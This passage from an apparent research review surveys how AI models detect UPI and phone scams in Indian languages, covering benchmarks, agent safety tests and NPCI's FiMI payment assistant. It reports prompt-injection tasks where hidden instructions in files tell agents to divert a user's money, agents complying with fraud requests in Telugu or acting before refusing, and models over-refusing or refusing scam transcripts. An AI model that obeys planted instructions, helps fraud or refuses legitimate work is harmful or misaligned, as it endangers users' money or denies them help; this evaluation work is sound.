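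A model could also advise the victim before a payment or just after it. Before the payment, the most useful advice is often a single fact, for example that receiving money needs no PIN or that police do not make arrests by video. Getting the victim to ask is difficult. In the survey, 40% of victims mentioned urgency as a tactic and 33% mentioned secrecy, both of which discourage people from checking. The CBI already has a chatbot that checks whether notices and summonses issued in its name are genuine.

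After the payment, a victim needs fast, up-to-date advice. They should call 1930 and the bank immediately, since the money may still be in an account that the bank can freeze. A model that explains the small-loss compensation scheme must also state that it starts on 1 January 2027. A reply in English, or a confused one in the victim's language, could delay these calls.

How much each point matters depends on whether the aim is to prevent more frauds or save more money. Better judgement of everyday messages could prevent many small losses, while good advice during a digital arrest would help fewer people but could save each of them lakhs of rupees.

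### Language and criminals' use of AI

None of the official figures above records the language of the victim, the caller or the message. They break fraud down by year, payment type, state, age or sex, so they can't be used to work out how much UPI fraud involves Hinglish or a regional language, or whether people who use those languages lose more money. Individual complaints may include the original messages, though, and police or court files may describe calls.

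The breakdown by age shows what a similar one for language could reveal. Senior citizens made 1,03,488 complaints in 2025 and lost ₹4,005 crore, according to *Cyber Fraud* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. They made under 4% of the portal's complaints that year but suffered about 17% of the losses, at an average of ₹3.9 lakh each. Women made 4,63,114 complaints and lost ₹3,765 crore, an average of about ₹81,000. (The two groups overlap, so the combined total of ₹7,769 crore in the headline probably counts older women twice.)

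A victim's state is a poor proxy for their language. In 2023-24, the banks recorded 55,537 frauds in Haryana and 16,573 in Uttar Pradesh, although both states are mainly Hindi-speaking and Uttar Pradesh has many times more people. Differences in where banks record frauds are a more likely explanation than language. The figures also include loan fraud and other crimes unrelated to messages.

Falvey and Hackwood report no results by language either. NPCI's awareness campaign, *Main Moorkh Nahi Hun* ("I am not a fool"), which runs in 12 Indian languages, is the clearest official recognition that language matters. The Ministry of Finance describes it as a way to reach rural areas but gives no evidence of its effect on fraud.

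Evidence on criminals' use of AI is almost as limited. The RBI lists deepfake impersonation among fraudsters' tactics but doesn't say how many cases there have been. In the GSMA survey, 10% of respondents, or about 50 people, believed that an AI-enabled scam had targeted them personally, but they had no reliable way of knowing. Someone may notice a strange video, but a fluent text message could come from a language model, a human writer or a template that criminals have used for years.

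## Tests of scam detection in Indian languages

Researchers can test whether a model recognises scams in Hindi or Bengali by translating English scams and giving the model both versions. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) used this method with phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into giving away money or passwords. The three models tested caught nearly all the phishing emails in every language, but two of them flagged far more legitimate emails in translation than in English.

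### Translated phishing emails

The team took 190 legitimate and 10 phishing emails from a public English collection and translated them into Hindi, Bangla (Bengali) and Chinese using a set of prompts. After they removed emails without usable text, 170 legitimate and 9 phishing emails remained in each language. Each model labelled every email as phishing or safe.

| Model | Language | Phishing caught (of 9) | Legitimate flagged (of 170) | False positive rate % | Precision % |
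|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 8 | 17 | 10.0 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4o | Hindi | 9 | 24 | 14.1 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4o | Bangla | 8 | 22 | 12.9 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 8 | 24 | 14.1 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | English | 8 | 4 | 2.4 | 66.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hindi | 9 | 42 | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Bangla | 9 | 52 | 30.6 | 14.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Chinese | 9 | 29 | 17.1 | 23.7 |
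| Grok-3 | English | 9 | 41 | 24.1 | 18.0 |
| Grok-3 | Hindi | 9 | 70 | 41.2 | 11.4 |
| Grok-3 | Bangla | 9 | 75 | 44.1 | 10.7 |
| Grok-3 | Chinese | 9 | 76 | 44.7 | 10.6 |

Hasan and colleagues publish only percentages, but these are enough to calculate the counts. For Claude in Bangla, 30.6% of 170 legitimate emails is 52 false alarms. Adding the nine phishing emails it caught gives 61 flagged emails, and 9 out of 61 is 14.8%, which matches the published precision. The same check works for the other eleven rows.

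Averaged over the three translated languages, Claude's false positive rate rose from 2.4% to 24.1%, Grok-3's from 24.1% to 43.3% and GPT-4o's from 10.0% to 13.7%. The rises for Claude and Grok-3 are too large to be chance. GPT-4o's could be chance, since it is five to seven extra false alarms per language. Hasan and colleagues conclude that Bangla was the most difficult language across the models, but this is true only of Claude. GPT-4o raised fewer false alarms in Bangla than in Hindi or Chinese.

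They also treat translation as an attack that helps phishing emails get past a detector. In their results, no model missed more phishing emails in translation than in English, but this is weak evidence because the test included only nine phishing emails. A model that catches only 72% of phishing emails would catch all nine about one time in 20. Claude's apparent improvement in Hindi comes from a single email.

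The false alarms may have more to do with translation than with Hindi or Bangla. Two of the study's three prompts list poor grammar as a sign of phishing, and a translated email can read oddly even when the original was normal. The paper does not specify which prompt the team used for the translated emails. Another experiment in the study fits this explanation. When GPT-4o rewrote phishing emails in polished business English, Claude missed 24 of 189, GPT-4o missed 8 and Grok-3 missed none. Claude was the most sensitive to polished writing, and its false alarms also rose the most in translation. If clumsy wording is the cause, models might raise fewer false alarms on emails that Hindi speakers wrote themselves. The study did not include such emails, which would be needed to test this, or any Hinglish or romanised text.

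All three models are now old. Two of them, Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave the fewest unsafe replies in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's *IndicSafe* comparison but raised the most false alarms in Hindi in this test. A model that handles sensitive questions safely in Indian languages can still be poor at telling scams from ordinary messages.

### When scams are one message in a hundred

About 5% of the emails in this test were phishing. If only 1% of the messages reaching a phone were scams, a detector with Claude's Hindi error rates would catch all 100 scams in 10,000 messages. It would also flag 24.7% of the 9,900 legitimate messages, or about 2,446. Only 100 of its 2,546 warnings would be correct, a precision of 3.9%, compared with 17.6% in the test.

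The same calculation for other shares of scams gives the following precision.

| Share of messages that are scams | With Claude's English rates | With Claude's Hindi rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 80% |
| 5%, as in the test | 67% | 18% |
| 1% | 28% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

When 1% of messages are scams, a detector that catches every scam must flag no more than about 1% of legitimate messages for half its warnings to be correct. None of the three models achieved this in any language. A person who receives 25 false warnings for every real one will probably start to ignore all of them.

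Scams can make up a larger share of messages when people choose which ones to check, which makes a warning more likely to be correct. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, collected 1,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam. They labelled 716 as scams, 118 as legitimate and the rest as uncertain. Excluding the uncertain posts, 86% were scams. At that share, a warning from a detector with Claude's Hindi error rates would be correct 96% of the time.

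Calling every message a scam would be correct 86% of the time, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Many people who ask want to know whether a worrying message from their bank is genuine, and a detector with a high false positive rate often labels genuine messages as scams. Its error rate on these messages could be higher than 24.7%, since a genuine message that worries someone probably looks more like a scam than the average genuine message does.

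### Real scams in English

Topcuoglu and colleagues added screenshots from image searches and messages from paid participants to the Reddit posts. Their benchmark has 2,742 items, of which 1,295 are scams, 645 are legitimate and 802 are too ambiguous to judge without further information, such as the sender's address. The models had to give each item one of these three labels. The table shows results for five of the nine models with a simple prompt.

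| Model | Scams labelled as scams % | Legitimate items labelled as legitimate % |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 92.4 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 82.9 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.5 | 1.9 |

The models again caught most scams but often failed to recognise legitimate messages, this time in English. o1, the best of the nine with this prompt, labelled about 620 of the 1,447 legitimate or ambiguous items as scams. The second column does not directly give a false positive rate, because a model could also label a legitimate message "uncertain".

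More detailed instructions helped some models. When Topcuoglu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of common signs of a scam, the share of legitimate items it recognised rose from 2.6% to 41.9%, while the share of scams it caught fell only from 95.8% to 91.8%. The same list made GPT-4o slightly worse at recognising legitimate items. A false positive rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and developers cannot assume that a prompt that works for one model will work for another.

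The benchmark includes no Indian languages. It dates from 2026, but all nine of its models were released in 2024 or earlier. Its results are therefore not evidence of how well the assistants people use in December 2026 detect scams, even in English.

*An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) also reports false alarms. It compares small models trained for scam detection with two commercial models, whose accuracy was 97% and 87%. The less accurate one, a Gemini model, flagged 351 harmless messages, apparently out of 1,426 (about 25%), while the other flagged 38. This difference suggests that the choice of model can matter as much as the change from English to Hindi did for Claude.

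### Persuasion in English and Chinese

Real scammers often send several messages, each adding pressure. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models resist this. The researchers identified 146 real frauds, including fake job offers, impersonation and online relationships, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 write new messages using the same strategies. After filtering, they had 2,141 messages. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote three more versions of each, for a total of 8,564 messages, half in English and half in Chinese. The first version adds details that make the fraud more credible, the second adds urgency and the third adds an emotional appeal.

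The tested model first receives the original message. If it asks for more details, it receives the next version, and this continues for up to four rounds. It succeeds if it identifies the fraud, and fails if it complies with the message's request or if its last reply still asks for details. GPT-4o mini judges each reply.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the most robust, while the success rates of others ranged from 38.92% to 83.27%. Models did notably worse in Chinese than in English. They also did much worse when told to play a particular person than when giving advice as an assistant.

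The Chinese result seems to conflict with the results for the translated emails, where no model missed more phishing in Chinese. The difference may come from the tasks. Hasan and colleagues told the models to look for phishing, which encourages suspicion. *Fraud-R1* gave the assistant only a general instruction to be helpful, so it had to notice the fraud on its own. A model could therefore be too suspicious when asked whether a message is a scam, but not suspicious enough when asked to help reply to it.

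Yang and colleagues cannot show whether the first half of this is true, because all the messages in *Fraud-R1* are fraudulent, and a model that rejected everything would score 100%. The benchmark also includes no Indian languages. Models have far more Chinese text than Tamil or Odia text to learn from, so the gap might be wider in Tamil and Odia, but the benchmark does not measure this.

### Text messages in Hindi, Hinglish and regional languages

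Researchers have published several collections of Indian text messages, but most are too small, contain too much English or are too loosely labelled to test scam detection in Indian languages well. Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues (2026), in *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses*, reviewed 14 text-message datasets. The only Indian dataset has 4,567 real messages in English, Hindi and Telugu, but only 400 are in Hindi or Telugu.

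Larger collections exist outside that review. *Spam SMS in Hindi Language*, by Elangovan and Abirami, provides 3,894 Hindi messages gathered by students. *Spam SMS in Dravidian Languages* has nearly 7,700 messages in English, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, including some Tamil in Latin letters. Both label messages as spam or not spam, and their spam is largely advertising and other unwanted messages. A shop's festival offer is spam but not fraud, so a test based on these labels would mark a model wrong for correctly judging that the offer is not a scam.

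*ScamShield IN* labels fraud and includes Indian patterns, such as a fake electricity bill with a payment link. But some of its labels are wrong or doubtful. It classes a quiz about choosing athletic shoes and an offer of a film clip as fraud because it considers unsolicited promotions "fraud-adjacent". Many of its messages are more than a decade old, and most are in English.

Hinglish fraud messages are even scarcer. Bolewar's *Hinglish & English Financial Scam/Fraud Text Dataset* contains 3,787 examples, but only 63 are in Hinglish, of which 35 are scams and 28 are harmless. Bolewar wrote the Hinglish messages by hand, based on frauds reported by Indian banks and police, including bank-verification, UPI, lottery, loan and electricity scams. Each type therefore has only a few examples, all in one person's style and spelling.

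Having only 28 harmless messages limits the test even more. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of up to about 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 harmless messages with no false positives.

A detector trained on this dataset could also learn that Hinglish is itself a sign of fraud, because scams make up 56% of the Hinglish messages but only about 19% of the English ones. It would then flag harmless Hinglish messages more often than harmless English ones. Adding several hundred harmless Hinglish messages to the dataset would reduce this risk.

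More fraud data exists in Bengali, though much of it comes from Bangladesh. The *Financial scams detection dataset* contains real scam messages in Bengali and English, including fake offers from bKash and Nagad, two Bangladeshi mobile payment services. A detector trained on these messages would learn brand names that seldom appear in West Bengal, where people use UPI.

Pritom and colleagues describe two other Bengali datasets in which a classifier could easily learn to judge messages by their length, which is irrelevant. In Bangla Barta, scam messages average 115 characters and other messages 56, so length alone separates many of them. In the other dataset, spam messages are shorter than legitimate ones, averaging 84 characters against 100. A classifier that relied on length in the first dataset would do badly on the second.

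Small trained classifiers, such as the detector of smishing (phishing by text message) in *Hybrid Machine Learning Model for Detecting Bangla Smishing Text* (2025), are especially prone to this problem because they learn from a single dataset. In English, Topcuoglu and colleagues found that their trained classifier was 59% accurate on messages from the same source as its training data, but only 39% accurate on about 60,000 messages from a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no special training for the task, scored about 60% on both. A Bengali or Hindi classifier's high score on its own dataset is therefore weak evidence of how well it would perform on the messages people receive on their phones.

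### Phone calls

The largest Hinglish collection, the *Indian Cyber Scam PhoneCall Hinglish Dataset*, has around 10,000 records about phone calls, but none is a real conversation. The records are typically one to four short sentences long, and software appears to have assembled them from a small stock of phrases. Among about 100 published rows, every harmless record has a greeting followed by one of ten sentences, such as *Cab 3 minute mein pahunch raha hai* ("The cab is arriving in three minutes").

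Because the records were assembled at random, some make little sense. One caller claims to be from a police investigation team and, in the next sentence, from Amazon. In others, a caller from a doctor's clinic says they have come home and want the door opened. Some requests for bank verification are categorised as "lottery" or "relative". The dataset lists some single-sentence calls as lasting more than four minutes, and the scams tend to have longer listed times than the harmless records. A classifier could score almost perfectly by memorising the ten harmless sentences.

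*Combating Phone Scams with LLM-based Detection* (2024) shows this weakness in other artificial call datasets. Simple classifiers scored above 0.99 on them by learning words that appeared mainly in the scam calls. When the researchers generated new scam calls without those words, performance fell sharply.

Hasnain's *Using LLM-Generated Data To Create A Roman Urdu Scam Call Detector* describes a detector for Roman Urdu, which is the closest relative of romanised Hindi because everyday spoken Urdu and Hindi share most of their grammar and vocabulary. Hasnain trained the detector on calls written by a language model, so it is easy to update when scammers change tactics. The same approach could quickly produce Hinglish training data, but testers would still need real calls to find out whether the detector works.

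Researchers have tested scam detection on real calls in other languages. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (Eren, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 50 scam calls and 50 ordinary ones from YouTube. Given written transcripts, the models averaged an F1 of about 0.99, and none flagged an ordinary call. Correcting the automatic transcripts by hand made almost no difference.

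This is the best evidence that models do not necessarily raise more false alarms outside English. It also fits the idea that awkward translation caused many of the false alarms in Hindi and Bangla, because the Turkish calls were originally in Turkish. But a whole call contains far more evidence than a short email, and scam calls that people choose to upload may be unusually obvious.

The models did slightly worse on the recordings, with an average F1 of about 0.97. Most of the drop came because some models refused to process calls that contained swearing, extortion or callers posing as police, and Eren and colleagues counted each refusal as a missed scam. Safety filters could therefore block a detector during a digital arrest, when the victim needs a warning. Transcribing the calls first avoided most of these refusals in Turkish, but doing this in Hinglish would require software that transcribes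 mixed speech accurately.

### Coverage of the documented frauds

Set against the main patterns of UPI and related fraud, the Indian-language material is concentrated on single messages.

| Fraud pattern | What a detector would have to judge | Closest Indian-language material |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-verification and bill messages | One text message | Bolewar's hand-written Hinglish messages |
| Collect requests, QR codes and false payments | A payment screen or image and the conversation around it | A few of the same messages, on UPI and cashback |
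| Fake customer care and screen sharing | A call that the victim makes, followed by an app installation | None of these datasets |
| Digital arrest | A long call, often by video | Single sentences in the *Indian Cyber Scam PhoneCall Hinglish Dataset* |

Models can be given transaction data as well as messages. In *Enhancing Trust and Safety in Digital Payments*, Dahiphale, Madiraju and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini records of UPI transactions, such as the amount and the payer's history. These records could help with QR-code fraud, but they do not test Gemini's grasp of Hindi or Hinglish.

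Long calls are the largest gap in these tests, because they account for some of the largest individual losses. A single sentence from a digital arrest call is a poor test, since a real police officer might also say that a phone number has come up in an investigation. The fraud becomes clear only from the demands that follow. A detector therefore has to track how the call develops, which may be hard for models. Kang, Choi and colleagues found in *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone* that accuracy remained low when models had to recognise the structure of a voice-phishing conversation.

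Eren and colleagues gave the models complete calls, but a warning after the call ends may come too late to stop the victim sending money. *It Warned Me Just at the Right Moment* (2025) tests detection while a call is in progress, using real and artificial transcripts in Chinese. An equivalent test for digital arrests would need recordings or transcripts of whole calls in Hindi, Hinglish and regional languages, with the moment of each demand marked, so that researchers could measure how often warnings came before the transfer. It would also need long, legitimate calls from banks, courier companies and police stations to measure false alarms.

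## Tests set in Indian payment and identity services

A payment app's chat assistant has to answer ordinary questions about payments and refuse to help with fraud. *Inspect India Evals* tests both with questions about Indian services. An exercise by AI safety institutes gives models simulated tools, so they can carry out a harmful request as well as describe how to do it.

### Legitimate and fraudulent questions about UPI and Aadhaar

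One module of *Inspect India Evals* covers UPI, digital lending, the national translation platform Bhashini, and Aadhaar, a biometric identity system with 1.39 billion people enrolled. The module specifies whether a model should answer or refuse each question. For example, the model should answer a user who asks what information they need to register for UPI, but refuse one who asks for a message that imitates a UPI fraud alert. The table shows how four kinds of model would score on these two questions.

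| Model's behaviour | Registration question | Fake fraud alert | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells them apart | Answers | Refuses | 100% |
| Helps with everything | Answers | Helps | 50% |
| Refuses everything | Refuses | Refuses | 50% |
| Gets both wrong | Refuses | Helps | 0% |

Including legitimate questions is an improvement, because a model cannot get full marks by refusing everything. But the expected behaviour covers only whether the model answers, not whether the answer is correct. A model could apparently pass even if it told a new user that they need a PIN to receive money. QR-code fraud relies on this false belief.

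The scores range from 20% to 100%, but each model received only five questions. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for each model's true success rate.

| Model | Score | Handled as expected | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| Sarvam-M 24B | 100% | 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 60% | 3 of 5 | 15–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 2 of 5 | 5–85% |
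| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 20% | 1 of 5 | 1–72% |

The paper describes the difference between the top two models and DeepSeek-R1 as statistically significant (p = 0.048). That test compares the best and worst of five models, chosen after the results were known, which makes a large gap more likely. Even if all five models had a true success rate of 64%, their average here, the best and worst would differ by four or more questions about 11% of the time. The paper also reports tests of this kind for four other modules, without adjusting for the number of tests.

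Five questions are also too few to cover the module's eight combinations of four subjects and two expected behaviours. The paper does not list which questions the models received. It lists the languages of its knowledge, refusal and jailbreak modules, but not of this one. The published examples are in English, so the scores are not evidence about Hindi, Hinglish or any regional language.

The paper distinguishes wrongful help from over-refusal but publishes only the combined score, so it is also unclear what the low-scoring models did wrong. It treats DeepSeek-R1's 20% as a sign of weak safeguards, but the same model refused all five requests in the suite's refusal module, so it may have refused legitimate questions here too. Scoring errors are also possible, since the suite's judge model was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models tested.

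These five questions strongly affect the India Fairness Index, which the paper offers as a guide to choosing a model for use in India. The index averages the scores of four modules, so a single payment or identity question changes it by 5 points. Gemma 2 leads Sarvam-M by only 6.5 points (83.1 to 76.6).

Sarvam-M's perfect score conflicts with *indic-safety-probe*, an informal check by Sudeep, which reports that the model wrote fraudulent payment emails in English and five Indian languages. Both results are weak evidence, because the perfect score comes from only five questions and Sudeep built the check alone in about 14 hours.

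### Agents with simulated payment tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a file reader, an email account or a payment function. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network of safety institutes behind the earlier ten-language exercise tested two agents on fraud and data leakage. The paper does not name the models. Model A is a larger closed-weight model, and Model B is a smaller open-weight one whose developer lists Hindi as a supported language. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is dated 17 July 2025, so both models are well over a year old.

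Each agent attempted 156 tasks in English and in eight other languages, including Hindi and Telugu. The tasks were of three kinds, each with its own rule for passing:

- In 93 tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as moving money out of stolen accounts. The agent passes only if it refuses outright.
- In 38 tasks, the user makes an ordinary request, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to someone else. The agent passes if the instruction has no effect, and fails if it refuses the ordinary request.
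- In 25 tasks, the user makes an ordinary request that is vague or carries a risk the user has not noticed, such as posting text that includes a password. The agent passes if it completes the task safely or asks for clarification.

For the Hindi version, Singapore's institute replaced some references to IBANs (international bank account numbers) with UPI, and replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money. Seah and colleagues acknowledge that these are not always exact equivalents. Changing a payment system's name does not reproduce how it works, and they do not describe any task built around a UPI PIN, a QR code or a collect request.

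People, not judge models, decided whether each agent had passed. The table shows the number of tasks passed, calculated from the published percentages. The English figures use the Japanese team's labels.

| Tasks | Number | Model A, English | Model A, Hindi | Model B, English | Model B, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 38 | 31 | 29 |
| Hidden instruction | 38 | 25 | 23 | 3 | 4 |
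| Ordinary but risky request | 25 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| **All tasks** | **156** | **88** | **75** | **41** | **41** |
| Fraud only | 77 | 41 | 34 | 30 | 21 |
| Data leakage only | 79 | 47 | 41 | 11 | 20 |

Seah and colleagues report average pass rates of about 37% in Hindi and 40% in English, but the gap varied by model and type of task. Model A passed 48% of tasks in Hindi and 57% in English, while Model B did about equally well in both. On fraud tasks, both models did worse in Hindi, by 9 percentage points for Model A and 12 for Model B. Model B's better results on data leakage in Hindi offset its lower fraud score.

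None of these drops is large enough to rule out chance. Each agent attempted each task only once, and different people labelled the two languages. The Canadian team's appendix lists 38 passes for Model B in English instead of 41, so labelling alone can shift a total by a few tasks.

### Translation and tool errors

An agent can fail a task without being unsafe. About 30% of ordinary tasks failed in English because the agent could not carry them out, and Seah and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Hindi. Translation caused some of these failures. In one task, an agent converted Hindi names into English before passing them to a tool that required an exact match, so the tool found nothing. The other agent kept the Hindi names and succeeded.

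These errors do not easily explain Model A's results on harmful requests, which account for eight of the 13 tasks it lost in Hindi. An agent can refuse before it uses any tool, so a broken tool should not prevent a refusal. Weaker safety in Hindi more likely explains those eight, though translation may have made some requests sound less harmful.

As in the chat tests, weak ability can look like safety. Agents often treated a hidden instruction as ordinary text and ignored it, which counts as a pass even if they did not recognise the danger. The Canadian team saw a similar effect in Farsi, where agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it.

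Some agents carried out a harmful request in Hindi and then ended with a refusal. A test that checks only the final reply would count this as safe. With a real payment tool, the agent could have sent the money before refusing. Detecting such cases is the clearest advantage of testing agents over testing chat replies.

Judge models would have been less reliable in Hindi than in English. The better of the two judges disagreed with people on 27% of fraud tasks and 25% of leakage tasks in Hindi, compared with 12% and 20% in English. The other, whose developer claims support only for English, disagreed on 44% and 52% in Hindi, compared with 16% and 34% in English. Both tended to be too lenient in Hindi.

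### A larger drop in Telugu

Model A's pass rate was about 25 percentage points lower in Telugu than in English, and Model B's was about 10 points lower. In one task, the user asked the agent to pose as customer service for a Kenyan mobile-money company and send a customer a link for changing their PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. Fake customer care is also common in UPI fraud, so this failure is directly relevant to India.

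Technical failures were also more common in Telugu. On leakage tasks, Model A failed to use its tools properly about 14% of the time in Telugu and 1.3% in English. On fraud tasks, it carried out only part of the harmful request 36% of the time in Telugu and 14% in English. Partial execution rightly counts as a failure because the agent did not refuse, but it does less harm than completing the fraud.

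The Canadian team suggests screening requests with a guard model. Granite Guardian, a small guard model from IBM, flagged 99% of the Telugu fraud prompts and 96.5% of the leakage prompts. Most of the 79 leakage tasks begin with an ordinary request, so flagging 96.5% of them all would mean blocking honest users. However, the percentage fits 28 of the 29 harmful leakage requests better than any count out of 79, which suggests that the team left out the ordinary ones. If so, the result shows good detection but gives no false positive rate.

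### Newer agents and longer conversations

More recent agents seem to have fewer technical problems in Indian languages. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next in seven languages, including Hindi, Urdu and Telugu. On harmless tasks, each model's average score in these three languages was within about 3 points of its English score. GPT-5.1 scored 77.8 in English, 77.5 in Hindi and 77.3 in Telugu.

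In conversations of up to ten turns, the models did not consistently help more with harmful tasks outside English. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable in Urdu than in English, Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi and Telugu, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference. Some of Qwen3-Next's apparent resistance came from poor tool use. Adding a safety instruction reduced Qwen3-Next's score on harmful tasks by about 40% in Hindi, but reduced its score on harmless tasks by only about 6%.

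These results suggest that the gaps between languages found in the joint exercise may not apply to newer agents. However, the tasks are not set in Indian payment services, so the results do not show how the same models would handle UPI or Aadhaar.

### Hinglish and the victim's side

None of these tests compares English or Hindi with Hinglish or romanised text. The Hindi tasks in the joint exercise came closest, because the translators kept some English words in Latin letters and wrote others, such as "private key", in Devanagari. Seah and colleagues report that the agents usually understood such mixtures. One agent matched "retail agent" written in Devanagari to the English term a tool expected, then answered in Hindi. These are individual observations about whether agents could do the tasks, not whether they would refuse harmful ones.

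Talokar and colleagues tested conversations of up to ten turns, and *Inspect India Evals* has a three-turn module, but in both the user is trying to get harmful help. Neither tests conversations in which the user is the victim, as in a digital arrest scam. A victim may ask how to raise a transfer limit or break a fixed deposit without mentioning the call. Each question is legitimate by itself, so an assistant would have to notice the pattern and warn the user. Refusal rates and pass rates on harmful requests do not measure whether it does.

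Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* describes a follow-up to the joint exercise that focuses on routine tasks in which nobody is attacking the agent. In India, the research lab AI4Bharat is developing safety and capability tests for Indian users, according to Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks* (2026). The article raises the question of whether popular models can recognise common Indian frauds and suspicious requests for Aadhaar details. The tests were not yet available when the article appeared in June.

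Tests set in Indian payment and identity services could show how a model's safety behaviour varies by language if they asked each question in English, Hinglish, and Hindi in both Devanagari and Roman script, and reported wrongful help and over-refusal separately.

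## Payment assistants and scam warnings in use

NPCI, which operates UPI, runs an assistant called UPI Help that answers users' questions about their payments. While building the assistant's language model, NPCI found that most of the user messages it studied were in Hinglish. It has published separate English and Hindi scores for how well the model carries out requests, but its safety scores combine all languages.

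### What UPI Help does

A user can ask UPI Help why a payment failed, file a complaint, or manage a mandate, which is a standing permission for automatic payments. NPCI's technical paper, *FiMI* (2026), gives this example of a typical complaint: *Mera upi txn pending h, paisa kta but usko nhi mila. Pls check.* The user is saying that a transaction is pending and the money has left their account but not reached the other person. The spellings *h*, *kta* and *nhi* are short for the Hindi words *hai*, *kata* and *nahin*.

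To answer, the model has to work out what the user wants, call a software tool that looks up the transaction, and explain the result. It has 20 tools, six of which handle transactions and mandates. One tool pauses a mandate and another cancels it permanently, so confusing the two could have lasting effects. UPI Help also gives advice on avoiding fraud, and its complaint topics include fraud disputes, so some victims may describe a scam to it before they tell anyone else.

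NPCI's technical paper lists English, Hindi and Hinglish as the supported languages. The February 2026 launch announcement instead described the assistant as a pilot in English, Hindi, Telugu and Bengali, with more languages to follow within six to eight months, according to FinTech BizNews' *NPCI Releases FiMI*. Millennium Post's *NPCI announces domain-specific AI language Model FiMI built for India’s payments ecosystem* lists the same four.

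The technical paper describes no training or tests in Telugu or Bengali, and NPCI kept only the English and Hindi parts of its general instruction data. Support for Telugu and Bengali could come from the original model, a translation step or later training.

In September 2026, NPCI launched another assistant, MyUPI, in its BHIM payment app. It supports English, Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Bengali, and more regional languages are planned, according to Business Today's *BHIM app gets MyUPI AI assistant with 24/7 multilingual UPI support* (2026).

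### How NPCI trained FiMI

FiMI stands for Finance Model for India. NPCI started from Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and trained it further in three stages.

| Stage | Material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training | Web text, mathematics, code, and financial and Hindi text | 68 billion tokens |
| General instruction training | Example requests and replies in English and Hindi, mostly mathematics and code | 18.2 billion tokens |
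| UPI training | Artificial customer conversations, mixed with some material from the earlier stages | About 110 million tokens |

After NPCI first filtered its pre-training text, Hindi made up about 36 billion of the remaining 2.2 trillion tokens (1.6%). Its share of the final 68 billion may be different. NPCI lists no separate source of Hinglish text for pre-training, so FiMI probably learned most of its Hinglish from the artificial conversations.

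To make those conversations realistic, NPCI studied how people describe UPI problems on social media. It classified 62.3% of the interactions as Hinglish, 17.2% as normal English and 10.2% as broken English. These figures are more relevant to payments than the earlier ones for X users and health messages, although people may write differently in a public complaint than in a private chat.

NPCI trained FiMI on newly written conversations rather than the posts themselves, because it could not rule out exposing personal data. Its staff wrote about 600 conversations, and Google's Gemma 3 27B generated many more in a similar style. Automatic format checks reduced the 183,000 generated samples to 153,000, and a large Qwen model then filtered out about 45,000 more for errors such as invented facts, leaving about 108,000.

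NPCI's experts rated the language of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 0.94 out of 1 and Gemma's at 0.84. NPCI still chose Gemma because GPT-4.1 runs only in the cloud, which conflicted with NPCI's compliance rules. FiMI therefore learned to handle Hinglish largely from Gemma's imitation of it, and may be less prepared for unusual spellings and phrasing.

Safety examples made up 109,500 of the 2.9 million general instruction examples used in training (3.8%) and about 5,000 of the 108,000 UPI samples (4.6%). The general safety examples draw on WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two public safety datasets in English. NPCI does not give the languages of the UPI safety samples.

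### Task scores in English and Hindi

NPCI tested whether FiMI calls the right tool with the right details. The table compares FiMI's F1 scores with those of Mistral's chat version of the same model. Missing, incorrect and unnecessary calls all lower the score.

| Task | Mistral, English | Mistral, Hindi | FiMI, English | FiMI, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a transaction | 88.9 | 85.6 | 93.5 | 92.6 |
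| Summarise mandates | 83.8 | 67.9 | 94.7 | 93.4 |
| Fetch one mandate | 33.6 | 7.2 | 76.2 | 75.5 |
| Pause a mandate | 15.4 | 4.1 | 42.0 | 40.5 |
| Cancel a mandate | 33.3 | 14.6 | 77.4 | 76.7 |
| Restart a mandate | 35.3 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 51.4 |

Averaged over the six tasks, Mistral scored 18.5 points lower in Hindi than in English, while FiMI scored only 3.6 points lower. Comparing overall scores favours FiMI, because NPCI trained it on these tools and Mistral was not trained on them. But FiMI's smaller gap is good evidence that targeted training can make a model nearly as useful in Hindi as in English.

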